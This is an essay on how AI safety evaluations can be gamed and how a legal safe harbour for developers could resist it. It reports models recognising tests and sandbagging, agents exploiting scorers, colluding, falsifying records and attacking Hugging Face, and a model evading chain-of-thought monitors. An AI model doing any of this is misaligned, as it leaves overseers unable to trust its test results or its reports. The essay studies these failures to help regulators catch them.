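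The researchers found the variants by collecting about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and using the models' answers about their own identity. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the findings. But they also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

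Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. This is correct, but a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise. If the margins of roughly 20 points are 95 percent ranges, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level by luck.

The practical benefit of private testing is less clear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent results from its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that even this gain disappears as new votes arrive.

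Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck on a model's score, but not the effect of tuning the model to please voters. Meta advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. New voters would probably have liked these answers too. According to Neowin, Arena ranked the unmodified version below rivals that were already months old.

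*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena's policy from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is less strict. Companies may still test several unreleased variants, and Arena marks the resulting scores as preliminary until it has enough new votes. If a company launches a model on Arena before its general release, it must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they are not.

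A safety regulator should ask the developer to list every variant it tested and explain why it chose the one it submitted. A clear drop in performance on newly drawn tasks suggests the developer selected a lucky result. If the tested model's fingerprint doesn't match the released model's, or the two models answer in noticeably different styles, the developer may have built a special version for the test.

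Developers can also pass a test by combining models that would each fail it. Suppose a rule allows dangerous answers to at most 10 percent of biology questions and 10 percent of hacking questions. One model gives dangerous answers to 16 percent of biology questions and no hacking questions, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a service that sends each request to one of them at random would give dangerous answers to 8 percent of each kind and pass. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that a regulator who sees only a service's outputs can deter all non-compliant providers and keep all compliant ones only if every mixture of non-compliant services also breaks the rule. Checklists with several separate limits usually fail this condition.

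The regulator could tighten the rule to cover such mixtures of models, but this would exclude some compliant providers. If the regulator has access to the developer's systems, a simpler option is to ask how many models the product uses and test each one. Without that access, it could repeat the same question many times and look for two distinct patterns of answers.

### Test questions in training data

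A developer can train a model on test questions without meaning to, because published questions spread across the websites where developers collect training data. Researchers can measure the effect by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, with about 1,200 new problems modelled on a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although many leading models showed little or no drop. Models more likely to reproduce the old questions word for word also tended to have larger drops.

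Training on questions that merely resemble the test can also raise a model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and doesn't represent the live leaderboard. This is a fair criticism of the paper's claims about the leaderboard, but a safety evaluation with a fixed set of tasks is more like ArenaHard than the live leaderboard.

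A high score on a test for dangerous abilities is bad for the developer, so accidentally training a model on the test's hacking tasks could make it fail the test. A developer that wanted to cheat would train the model to refuse or do badly on those particular tasks, while leaving its ability to do similar ones intact. A developer can cheat on a test of safeguards in the same way, by training the model to refuse the 500 harmful requests in a known test while it still answers reworded versions.

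In both cases, a regulator can look for a gap between old tasks and new ones. Suppose the model solves 4 of the laboratory's 40 hacking tasks but 12 of 40 new tasks that specialists judged equally difficult. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 5 percent of the time. The gap would be a good reason to test more new tasks, but it wouldn't prove cheating. The regulator should also search the training data for the test questions. Finding none would be only weak reassurance, because the developer may have used reworded copies.

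### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen used its knowledge of the official emissions test to cheat on it. American regulators tested cars in a laboratory, on rollers, using published driving schedules. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected these tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

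In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on real roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so neither the equipment nor diesel engines in general could explain the gap.

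The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted to the software only in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. By then it had been selling the cars in the United States for about seven years. The scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion. A penalty of that size should have made the cheating unprofitable, so the people responsible probably thought discovery was very unlikely. Large fines won't deter AI developers either if they don't expect anyone to check.

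An AI developer could do something similar with much less engineering. It knows which accounts the evaluator uses, and often which harness, so it could apply stricter filters to those accounts or send their requests to a safer model. To check, the regulator should buy access through ordinary customer accounts and run some of the same tasks. Customers may get different settings for innocent reasons, such as being on a cheaper plan, but the developer should be able to explain any differences. The regulator can also inspect the code that decides how the service handles each account. If the developer refuses to show that code, the regulator can still compare accounts, just as West Virginia's engineers found the gap without seeing Volkswagen's software.

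### Random audits and checks on outcomes

Regulators can also make a known rule harder to exploit by varying whom they audit and by checking whether harm occurs. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) tests both ideas in a simulation with 80 firms in each market, a regulator, consumers, and a legal limit on how risky a firm's conduct can be. In each of 240 periods, every firm chooses among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to breaking it openly. The firms learn which strategies are profitable and copy successful competitors. The simulation was run 30 times for each set of rules, and the results are averages over the last 30 percent of each run.

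The simulation compares vague rules with precise, machine-readable ones. Random audit margins vary how close a firm can get to the limit before it attracts attention. Outcome checks trigger an intervention when a delayed, imperfect measure of harm is too high.

| Rules | Firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
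| Precise, updated when problems appear | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise, updated, with random audit margins and outcome checks | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Precise rules helped firms find the limit and stay just inside it, and harm increased. Updating the rules reduced harm slightly but had no reliable effect on how many firms stayed close to the limit. Adding random margins and outcome checks reduced both harm and the number of firms near the limit, without increasing the expected number of audits. But harm fell only to about its level under vague rules, and 80 percent of firms' choices were still risky strategies near or beyond the limit.

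The outcome checks accounted for almost all of the reduction in harm. In a smaller set of 12 runs, harm was 0.177 with both measures, 0.179 without the random margins and 0.197 without the outcome checks. Auditing a third more often, without either measure, left harm at 0.196.

These numbers come from a simulation in which he chose the costs, profits and harm of each strategy and left out courts, lobbying and political delay, so they are not estimates of how real companies behave. The statistical tests show only that the results hold across random runs of the same model. The reduction in crowding also disappears if "just inside the limit" includes firms somewhat further from it. The simulation shows that this kind of gaming could follow from simple assumptions, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be for AI.

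Outcome checks would probably be less effective for frontier models than in the simulation, because the worst harms are rare and may be irreversible. A regulator can't wait for a catastrophe to learn that a model that passed was dangerous, so it would have to use earlier signals, such as near misses and reports of criminals using the model. Random audits don't depend on harm occurring first, so they may matter more for AI than He's results suggest. He recommends using randomness only to choose whom to inspect, so that companies still know what the law requires. In the sample protocol, the pass mark would stay public, but a developer would not know in advance whether the regulator would order extra testing after a narrow pass.

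A cluster of results just on the passing side of the limit is a warning sign, but it can have an innocent explanation. A more precise test can also reveal a cluster that was already there, so a change in the regulator's measurements doesn't necessarily mean that firms changed their conduct. If several developers report scores just below a danger threshold, the regulator should retest those models on new tasks. Scores that stay just below the threshold suggest that the developers aimed for it and reached it, while scores that rise above it suggest that they prepared for the test.

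## When the model itself behaves differently under test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat on the emissions test, so investigators could look for the people responsible and the state could punish the company. A frontier model can also behave differently in tests than in real use, even if no one decided to deceive the regulator. Developers train a model on huge amounts of text and reward it for completing tasks instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and during training it may learn to recognise tests and act differently in them. The test result can then mislead both the developer and the evaluator, even if the developer hands over the right model and the evaluator follows the protocol exactly.

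Fines are little use here because they can't deter a developer that is wrong about its own model. The score also doesn't show whether a person told the model to underperform. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report allows that humans could instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, or that the model could do so unprompted.

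### Evaluation awareness, sandbagging and exploiting the scorer

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an ability, distinct from any tendency to act on it. If a model recognises a test but behaves as it would anywhere else, its awareness does not distort the result.

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test of ability. In the hypothetical laboratory's test, a sandbagging model would be able to break into the simulated office network but would fail on purpose. Its record could look just like that of a model without the ability.

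Exploiting the scorer means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. Such cheating inflates the score if the evaluator doesn't notice, whereas sandbagging lowers it. Cheating is also easier to catch, because the evaluator can examine each apparent success. Sandbagging leaves only failures to examine, and a safe model would also fail a test of a dangerous ability.

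### How often models recognise a test

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. They measured "verbalised" awareness, meaning that the model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test.

Developers published much higher figures in 2026, but they measured different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with new models and searched the models' reasoning for signs of test awareness. Apollo did a similar search in six settings designed to tempt a model into deception or sabotage. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted a transcript only if readings of the model's internal states connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, according to the definition quoted in *Anthropic should measure the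 effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK's AISI, gave 12 models a mix of test and real-use transcripts and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Who measured it | What counts as awareness | Result |
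|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on replayed coding tasks | The model's reasoning shows it | GPT-6 Astra 9.6%; GPT-5.6 Sol 2.8%; original real traffic 0.76% |
| Apollo Research, on deception and sabotage | The model's reasoning expresses it | Astra 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort; GPT-5.5 27.7% at the same effort as Astra's 41.1% |
| Anthropic, in automated audits | Internal readings link it to a concrete choice | Mythos 5.2 43%; Opus 5.5 36%; Mythos 5.1 35%; Opus 5 32% |
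| Li and colleagues, on 746 transcripts | The model sorts tests from real use when asked | AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89 |

These figures do not form one rising series. Astra's rate is 9.6 percent in one row and 50.6 percent in another, mostly because Apollo's settings look more like tests than replayed office work does. Verbalised awareness is also a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The sorting test may instead overstate awareness, because a model that gives the right answer when asked may never have considered the question unprompted.

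Small choices in the method also affect the results. Li and colleagues found that the choice of model that wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11 percent of the variation in scores and could change the models' ranking. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes did little better than chance on another. A rule that capped "evaluation awareness" at some percentage would mean very little unless it also specified how to measure it.

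The trend toward greater test awareness is still fairly clear. The newest model from each of the three American companies scored highest in its family on the sorting test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near American levels within months.

### Whether recognising a test changes what a model does

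In the same 2025 study, the researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid "covert actions", which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, but the training also made the model mention tests more often. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* explains that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed mentions of testing from the models' reasoning, and less common when they added such mentions. Some of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests.

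Two versions of the same product can respond very differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports giving Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Few real tests include such a plain statement that they are tests.

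Other researchers have found much weaker effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one team that found verbalised awareness had limited influence on behaviour, and another that found compliance differed by more than 1 percent in only five of 25 models.

Models can also, unexpectedly, behave worse under test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behavior in a safety test with their behavior in similar real coding work. The test checks whether a model respects barriers such as access restrictions. All six respected barriers less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though they mentioned being in a test more often there (57 to 84 percent of cases, against 5 to 24 percent in real use).

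The model's success depended on its guess about the purpose of the test. When it guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61 percent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 23 percent of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for a malicious instruction. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

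AISI encountered a similar problem when it put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking tests. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against simulated targets outside the test, such as open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. AISI notes that if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But the result is still a concern, because models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before attacking them.

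A regulator can't correct for this effect by adding a fixed margin to every score, because its size and direction depend on the model and the test. It should ask for an estimate of the effect in each evaluation it relies on. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives the 43 percent figure for Mythos 5.2 but little indication of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour. That is a serious omission, because the size of that change is what a regulator needs to know.

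### One model, three scoring rules

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how exploiting the scorer can affect whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model if the upper end of the uncertainty range for its 50% time horizon exceeded 100 hours.

| Scoring rule written into the law | METR's estimate (95% range) | What the regulator would have to conclude |
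|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | No extra safeguards |
| Leave cheating attempts out | About 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Extra safeguards, although the best estimate is below the limit |
| Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Extra safeguards |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that by the first rule, which METR normally uses, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A regulator bound to that rule would have treated Sol as an unremarkable model, partly because Sol had found ways around the tasks instead of doing them. The opposite rule would have credited Sol with weeks of work it hadn't done. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, so that wasn't a neutral choice.

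METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, so the right entry under a protocol like the sample one would have been "no result". A statute that required a number wouldn't have allowed that. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so before recording "no result", an evaluator could rewrite the tasks and run them again, provided it reports both sets of results.

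### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's own cyber evaluations went much further to satisfy a scorer. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of them accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company outside the test.

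METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing the answers. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each result.

Faulty tasks and a strong drive to pass were enough to start this, even if nobody at OpenAI wanted a false score. The sample protocol requires two specialists to solve every task first, which would have removed the impossible tasks but would not have stopped a model from cheating on hard but solvable ones.

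The incident also weakens two kinds of evidence that regulators rely on, the record of what an agent did and the number of trials. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records it examined, always on a small scale, so a regulator that wants to review an evaluation should insist on logs that the model can't alter. The number of trials is weaker evidence when agents share what they learn, because their attempts aren't independent.

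METR's account has limits of its own. Its team had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The data didn't include every message. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

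Most measurements of awareness depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its reasoning contained. In one test, OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words. Among reasoning passages of similar length, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent.

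Astra could underperform in evaluations without being caught when OpenAI told it to, even against monitors built to detect sandbagging. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra is capable of this but don't measure how likely it is to do it without such instructions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text.

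Monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning are much better at detecting sabotage than those that see only its reasoning. In OpenAI's test, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that had the full record. Seeing the actions helps least with sandbagging, because a deliberate failure and a genuine one may involve the same actions.

Good results are harder to interpret when a model behaves differently under test. In June, METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra then did far better than Sol. In a test with a planted opportunity to attack systems outside the assigned task, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4 percent of runs at maximum effort and Astra in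 none. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

OpenAI takes such results, together with others, as evidence that Astra is better aligned, or behaves more as its developer intends. Apollo believed that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days and saw frequent signs of test awareness. A real improvement seems likely to explain at least part of the difference, because Astra also received about half as many serious flags as Sol in the replayed office tasks. The gap was slightly larger, at 57 percent, among tasks where neither model mentioned a test. But identifying those tasks relies on the models' reasoning, which has become less informative.

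### What 300 clean trials prove if the model recognises most of them

The laboratory's 300 failed break-ins gave a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 percent on the model's success rate, assuming that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. If it instead recognises some trials as tests and always fails those on purpose, only the unrecognised trials provide evidence about real use. With *u* unrecognised trials and no successes, the bound becomes roughly 3/*u*.

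| Trials recognised as tests | Trials not recognised | Upper bound on success in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 150 | 150 | 2% |
| 240 | 60 | 5% |
| 285 | 15 | 18% |
| 300 | 0 | No bound |

If the model recognises 80 percent of the trials, the laboratory needs 1,500 trials to get back to the original 1 percent. If the model recognises every trial, the laboratory cannot get back to that figure by running more.

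The table assumes the worst case, in which the model never succeeds in trials it recognises. More generally, let *k* be the model's success rate in recognised trials divided by its rate in unrecognised ones. If the model recognises 240 of the 300 trials, the bound is approximately 3/(60 + 240*k*). The bound is 1 percent when recognition makes no difference (*k* = 1) and 5 percent in the worst case (*k* = 0). peralice's figures concern cheating, not break-ins, but they illustrate the calculation. Fable 5.2's drop from 34 to 7 percent gives a *k* of about 0.21 and a bound of 2.7 percent, while Fable 5.1's much smaller drop gives a bound of 1.1 percent.

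The laboratory doesn't know which trials the model recognised as tests, or even how many. If the model's reasoning mentions a test in 40 percent of trials, the share it recognised is probably higher. The trials it didn't recognise may also be unusual, for example because they were the simplest. A regulator should assume a pessimistic recognition rate. If the evaluator can't rule out that the model recognised every trial, the regulator should treat a clean result as a finding only about how the model behaves in tests.

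### Making tests more realistic

Replaying real work is the most developed way to make a test look like ordinary use. OpenAI's replays showed that Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, for example by extracting a service's secret credential to investigate a fault. The replays also allowed a comparison of rates, with Astra receiving 34 serious flags and Sol 73 across the same tasks.

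The replays were still distinguishable from genuine records. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistencies in the simulated tools can give a test away, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Replays of ordinary tasks are also bad at revealing rare failures. Neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity, but even if every replay had passed as real and the monitor had missed nothing, 54,218 clean tasks could not rule out a rate of one such failure in every 18,000.

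Hacking tests are also hard to make realistic, because the most realistic target is a real network and attacking one could harm outsiders. AISI avoided that risk by having other models simulate every response, but Astra sometimes spotted inaccuracies in the simulation.

### Comparing the test with real use

Records of real use provide a direct check on whether a test predicts how models behave outside it. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison found a gap of up to 37 points between test scores and real use, but models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A regulator could reasonably use such a test to rank models without treating its scores as real failure rates.

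Before a model's first release, these records can come only from internal use by the developer's staff. They cover only what users asked for, monitors miss some misbehaviour, and safeguards that block a harmful action also prevent anyone from seeing what the model would have done next. For break-ins, the records are most useful when they contradict a clean result. A few months without a reported attack would prove little, because criminals have good reason to hide a successful one.

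### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internal computations can reveal that it recognises a test even when it never writes this down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six open-weight models, whose internals anyone can examine. It used a linear probe, a statistical classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The probe separated test prompts from real-use prompts in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each model. That score is high enough to show that the models represent the difference, but far too low to identify which 60 of the laboratory's 300 trials went unrecognised. The probe could also be responding to a feature of the prompts that does not affect the model's behaviour.

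A stronger method is to suppress the internal signal and see whether behaviour changes. In an experiment described in an Anthropic system card, which Ivanov quotes in a forum thread, suppressing one signal associated with testing moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing other signals, including random ones for comparison, had much smaller effects. This is some of the best available evidence that recognising a test improves a model's behaviour, and it gives evaluators a rough way to estimate the size of the effect. The method can't show that researchers found every relevant signal, and it requires white-box access, which few outside evaluators have.

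### Training the model to reveal its ability

Extra training is a more direct test for sandbagging. The evaluator trains the model on correct solutions and checks whether its score on different tasks rises by more than so little training could explain. In a 2025 exercise by AISI and its partners, one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The second team couldn't reliably identify them from their answers or internals. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so a higher score alone doesn't prove sandbagging.

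People had trained those models to underperform, and a model that came to do so on its own might be harder to correct with this method. The method also needs correct solutions, which may not exist for the hardest attacks, and it requires the developer to let an outsider train the model. It can't measure how a model tends to behave, because the training changes that too.

For the laboratory's claim about break-ins, however, extra training is the most valuable of these checks. The claim is about what the model can do, so if the model succeeds after a little training, the regulator doesn't need to know why it failed 300 times before. The laboratory already has specialists' solutions to its simulated networks. It could train a copy of the model on the solutions to a third of the networks and test it on the rest. Success would refute the claim, and continued failure would support it better than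 another thousand ordinary trials, because if the model recognised ordinary trials as tests, running more of them wouldn't fix the problem.

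## Limiting and withdrawing the protection

Extra training can reveal a hidden ability months after a model passes its evaluation. By then the public may be using the model, and the developer may be relying on the legal protection it earned by passing. A safe harbour therefore needs rules on what a developer must do to stay protected, what ends the protection, and what happens to people harmed while it was in force.

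### Eight conditions and what they cost

A law could give developers that pass an evaluation a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, limited to the kind of harm the evaluation covered. Eight further conditions would make it harder to earn or keep that presumption with a gamed result.

| Condition | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer discloses every attempt, including private practice runs | Showing the regulator only the best of many results | Developers may practise less and find fewer faults early |
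| The evaluator draws secret tasks at random | Preparing the model for known tasks | Someone must build and guard a large pool, and outsiders can't check its quality |
| The regulator retests some protected models at random | Treating the evaluator's account differently; carelessness after the pass | Scarce evaluators spend time on models that are mostly fine |
| The developer reports later evidence against the pass | Relying on a pass the developer knows is wrong | Developers may avoid looking for such evidence |
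| The protection expires | Better attack tools and outdated tests | Repeated fees and a queue of renewals |
| A change to the model or its tools ends the protection until a retest | Releasing something the evaluator never tested | Delays to useful updates, including security fixes |
| The protection weakens or stops above a set amount of harm | One false pass protecting a developer after a catastrophe | Developers lose protection from the claims they fear most |
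| Concealment ends the protection | Hiding bad results from the evaluator or regulator | Lawsuits about who knew what, and when |

The sample protocol for office networks already includes secret tasks and requires that the regulator receive every result. These two conditions don't cause an honest developer much trouble, but some of the others can backfire.

A duty to report later evidence gives developers a reason not to look for any. The law can reduce this problem by letting developers that report on time keep their protection for harm that happened before the report. It can also assign part of the search to people outside the company, who have less to lose from bad news.

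A strict rule on model changes can make products less safe. A developer that discovers a flaw in its filters shouldn't have to choose between fixing it and keeping its protection. The law could let the protection continue for 30 days after a change that only tightens safeguards, while the evaluator runs a short test. New tools, extra training and higher limits on computing power would still end the protection immediately, because they can add abilities.

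If evaluators fall behind, a developer's protection could expire even though it applied for renewal in good time. But an open-ended extension would recreate the problem of clearance by lapse of time. A single 30-day extension, available only to developers that applied at least two months before the expiry date, would be a fair compromise.

### Less protection for larger harms

Dean Ball's 2025 proposal would have protected certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball has also discussed two ways to limit this protection. The immunity could become a rebuttable presumption above a certain amount of harm, or developers could become liable after the fact for harm serious enough that they lose their certification.

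Ball pointed out a practical difficulty with a threshold based on harm, although he thought it was probably solvable. Courts usually work out damages during a lawsuit, but here the judge would need an estimate at the start to know which rule applied. Suppose the threshold is $50 million and criminals use the same technique to spoil the stock in ten medicine warehouses, at a cost of $20 million each. The court would have to decide whether this was ten attacks below the threshold or one $200 million attack above it.

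American mortgage law avoids this difficulty. Under rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act, a lender that makes a "qualified mortgage", a loan without certain risky features, is safe from claims that it ignored whether the borrower could repay. If the interest rate is well above the market average, the lender gets only a rebuttable presumption of compliance. The lender knows the rate when it makes the loan, so it knows how well the law protects it. An AI law could tie the strength of the protection to something the developer knows at release, such as whether it offers the model to everyone or only to vetted customers.

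Ball also doubts that liability for catastrophes makes developers much more careful, because a catastrophe would bankrupt most of them anyway and companies tend to ignore risks of that size. He may be right about deterrence, but limiting the harm that the protection covers also helps victims of a catastrophe, who could claim whatever money the developer has left.

### How far back a withdrawal should reach

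Ball's other idea, liability after revocation, raises the question of when the protection ends. Suppose a model passes in March, its developer learns in May that the pass was wrong, and the regulator withdraws the protection in July. The law could treat the protection as having ended in any of those three months.

Developers get the most certainty if the protection ends in July, because they can rely on a pass until the regulator tells them otherwise. But a company that suffers an attack in June would have to overcome the presumption, even though the developer already knew about the danger. Victims do best if the protection ends in March, as though the model had never passed. The pass would then be worth little to developers, because they would lose its protection whenever the evaluation was wrong.

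The date the protection ends should depend on how the developer behaved. If the developer reported the new evidence on time, the protection should last until the regulator withdraws it. If it didn't, the protection should end on the day the report was due. If it passed the evaluation by hiding something, it should be treated as never having had the protection. These rules give a developer that finds unfavorable evidence a strong reason to report it quickly, since each day of delay exposes it to more claims.

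The size of the penalty also affects whether regulators use it. In Ball's design, the government can revoke a private certifier's licence, and every developer that the certifier approved then loses its immunity. Ball acknowledges that revocation would be very expensive for a state, and he expects the threat to make certifiers careful about major harms. However, officials will be slow to impose a penalty that also hits careful developers. Regulators should be able to withdraw protection from one model at a time.

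### Whether an honest developer should lose its protection

A developer can follow every rule and still have a model that passed an evaluation by deliberately underperforming. As soon as the regulator has good evidence of this, the presumption should stop applying to future harm, because it was based only on a finding that is now in doubt. The regulator shouldn't have to prove that anyone was at fault, since ending the presumption isn't a punishment.

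Past harm is a harder case. The developer can argue that it couldn't have known about the model's deception, that the evaluator missed it too, and that losing the protection can't deter something the developer didn't choose to do. The victim can reply that the developer trained the model, earns money from it and was in the best position to examine it. Always excusing deceived developers would also reward those that didn't check, and would let dishonest ones blame the model for a low score they had arranged themselves.

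A reasonable compromise is to let the developer keep the presumption for past harm only if it proves that it took the available steps to detect underperformance. It might have to show that it let the evaluator train a copy of the model and passed on any signs in its own records that the model recognized tests. The developer should have to prove this because it holds the documents.

Some victims would still get no compensation because they couldn't prove carelessness. A levy on protected developers could cover these losses up to a fixed amount, but it would be hard to price. Ball has noted that insurers avoid this market because nobody can model the risks.

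### Evaluators who stay after the pass

Embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work with access similar to an employee's, can provide new evidence after a regulator has accepted a passing result. In a September 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend running these assessments continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Other industries already work this way. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

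Embedded evaluators can see things that testing the finished model would miss. They can examine versions saved during training, because a tendency to deceive may appear partway through and then become invisible before release. They can also read incident logs, interview engineers, and check whether an earlier fix still works after an update. During its pilot at Anthropic, for example, METR found a fault that left some agents' work unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

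These arrangements can expose a company's secrets. Evaluators may overhear conversations unrelated to their work, and they keep what they learn about how the company's engineers solve problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, limits on taking notes off site, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less risk in some respects than employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

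Evaluators' records can also end up in court. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. If embedded assessments stay voluntary, a developer that hosts evaluators may create evidence against itself while a more secretive rival does not. A safe harbour could correct this by making embedded assessment a condition of the presumption, so that the rival would have to defend itself without the presumption.

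Capture is a slower problem, because evaluators who work beside the same engineers for a year may start to see things the company's way or hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues propose rotating evaluators, but each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems, and there are few qualified people. They also suggest that evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings. This is probably more practical in such a small field.

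Their paper also discusses exit clauses, which would let a developer block publication of the findings. These clauses might persuade more companies to join a voluntary scheme, but a developer that uses one should lose its presumption the same day. Otherwise, it could keep its legal protection by suppressing the evidence against it.

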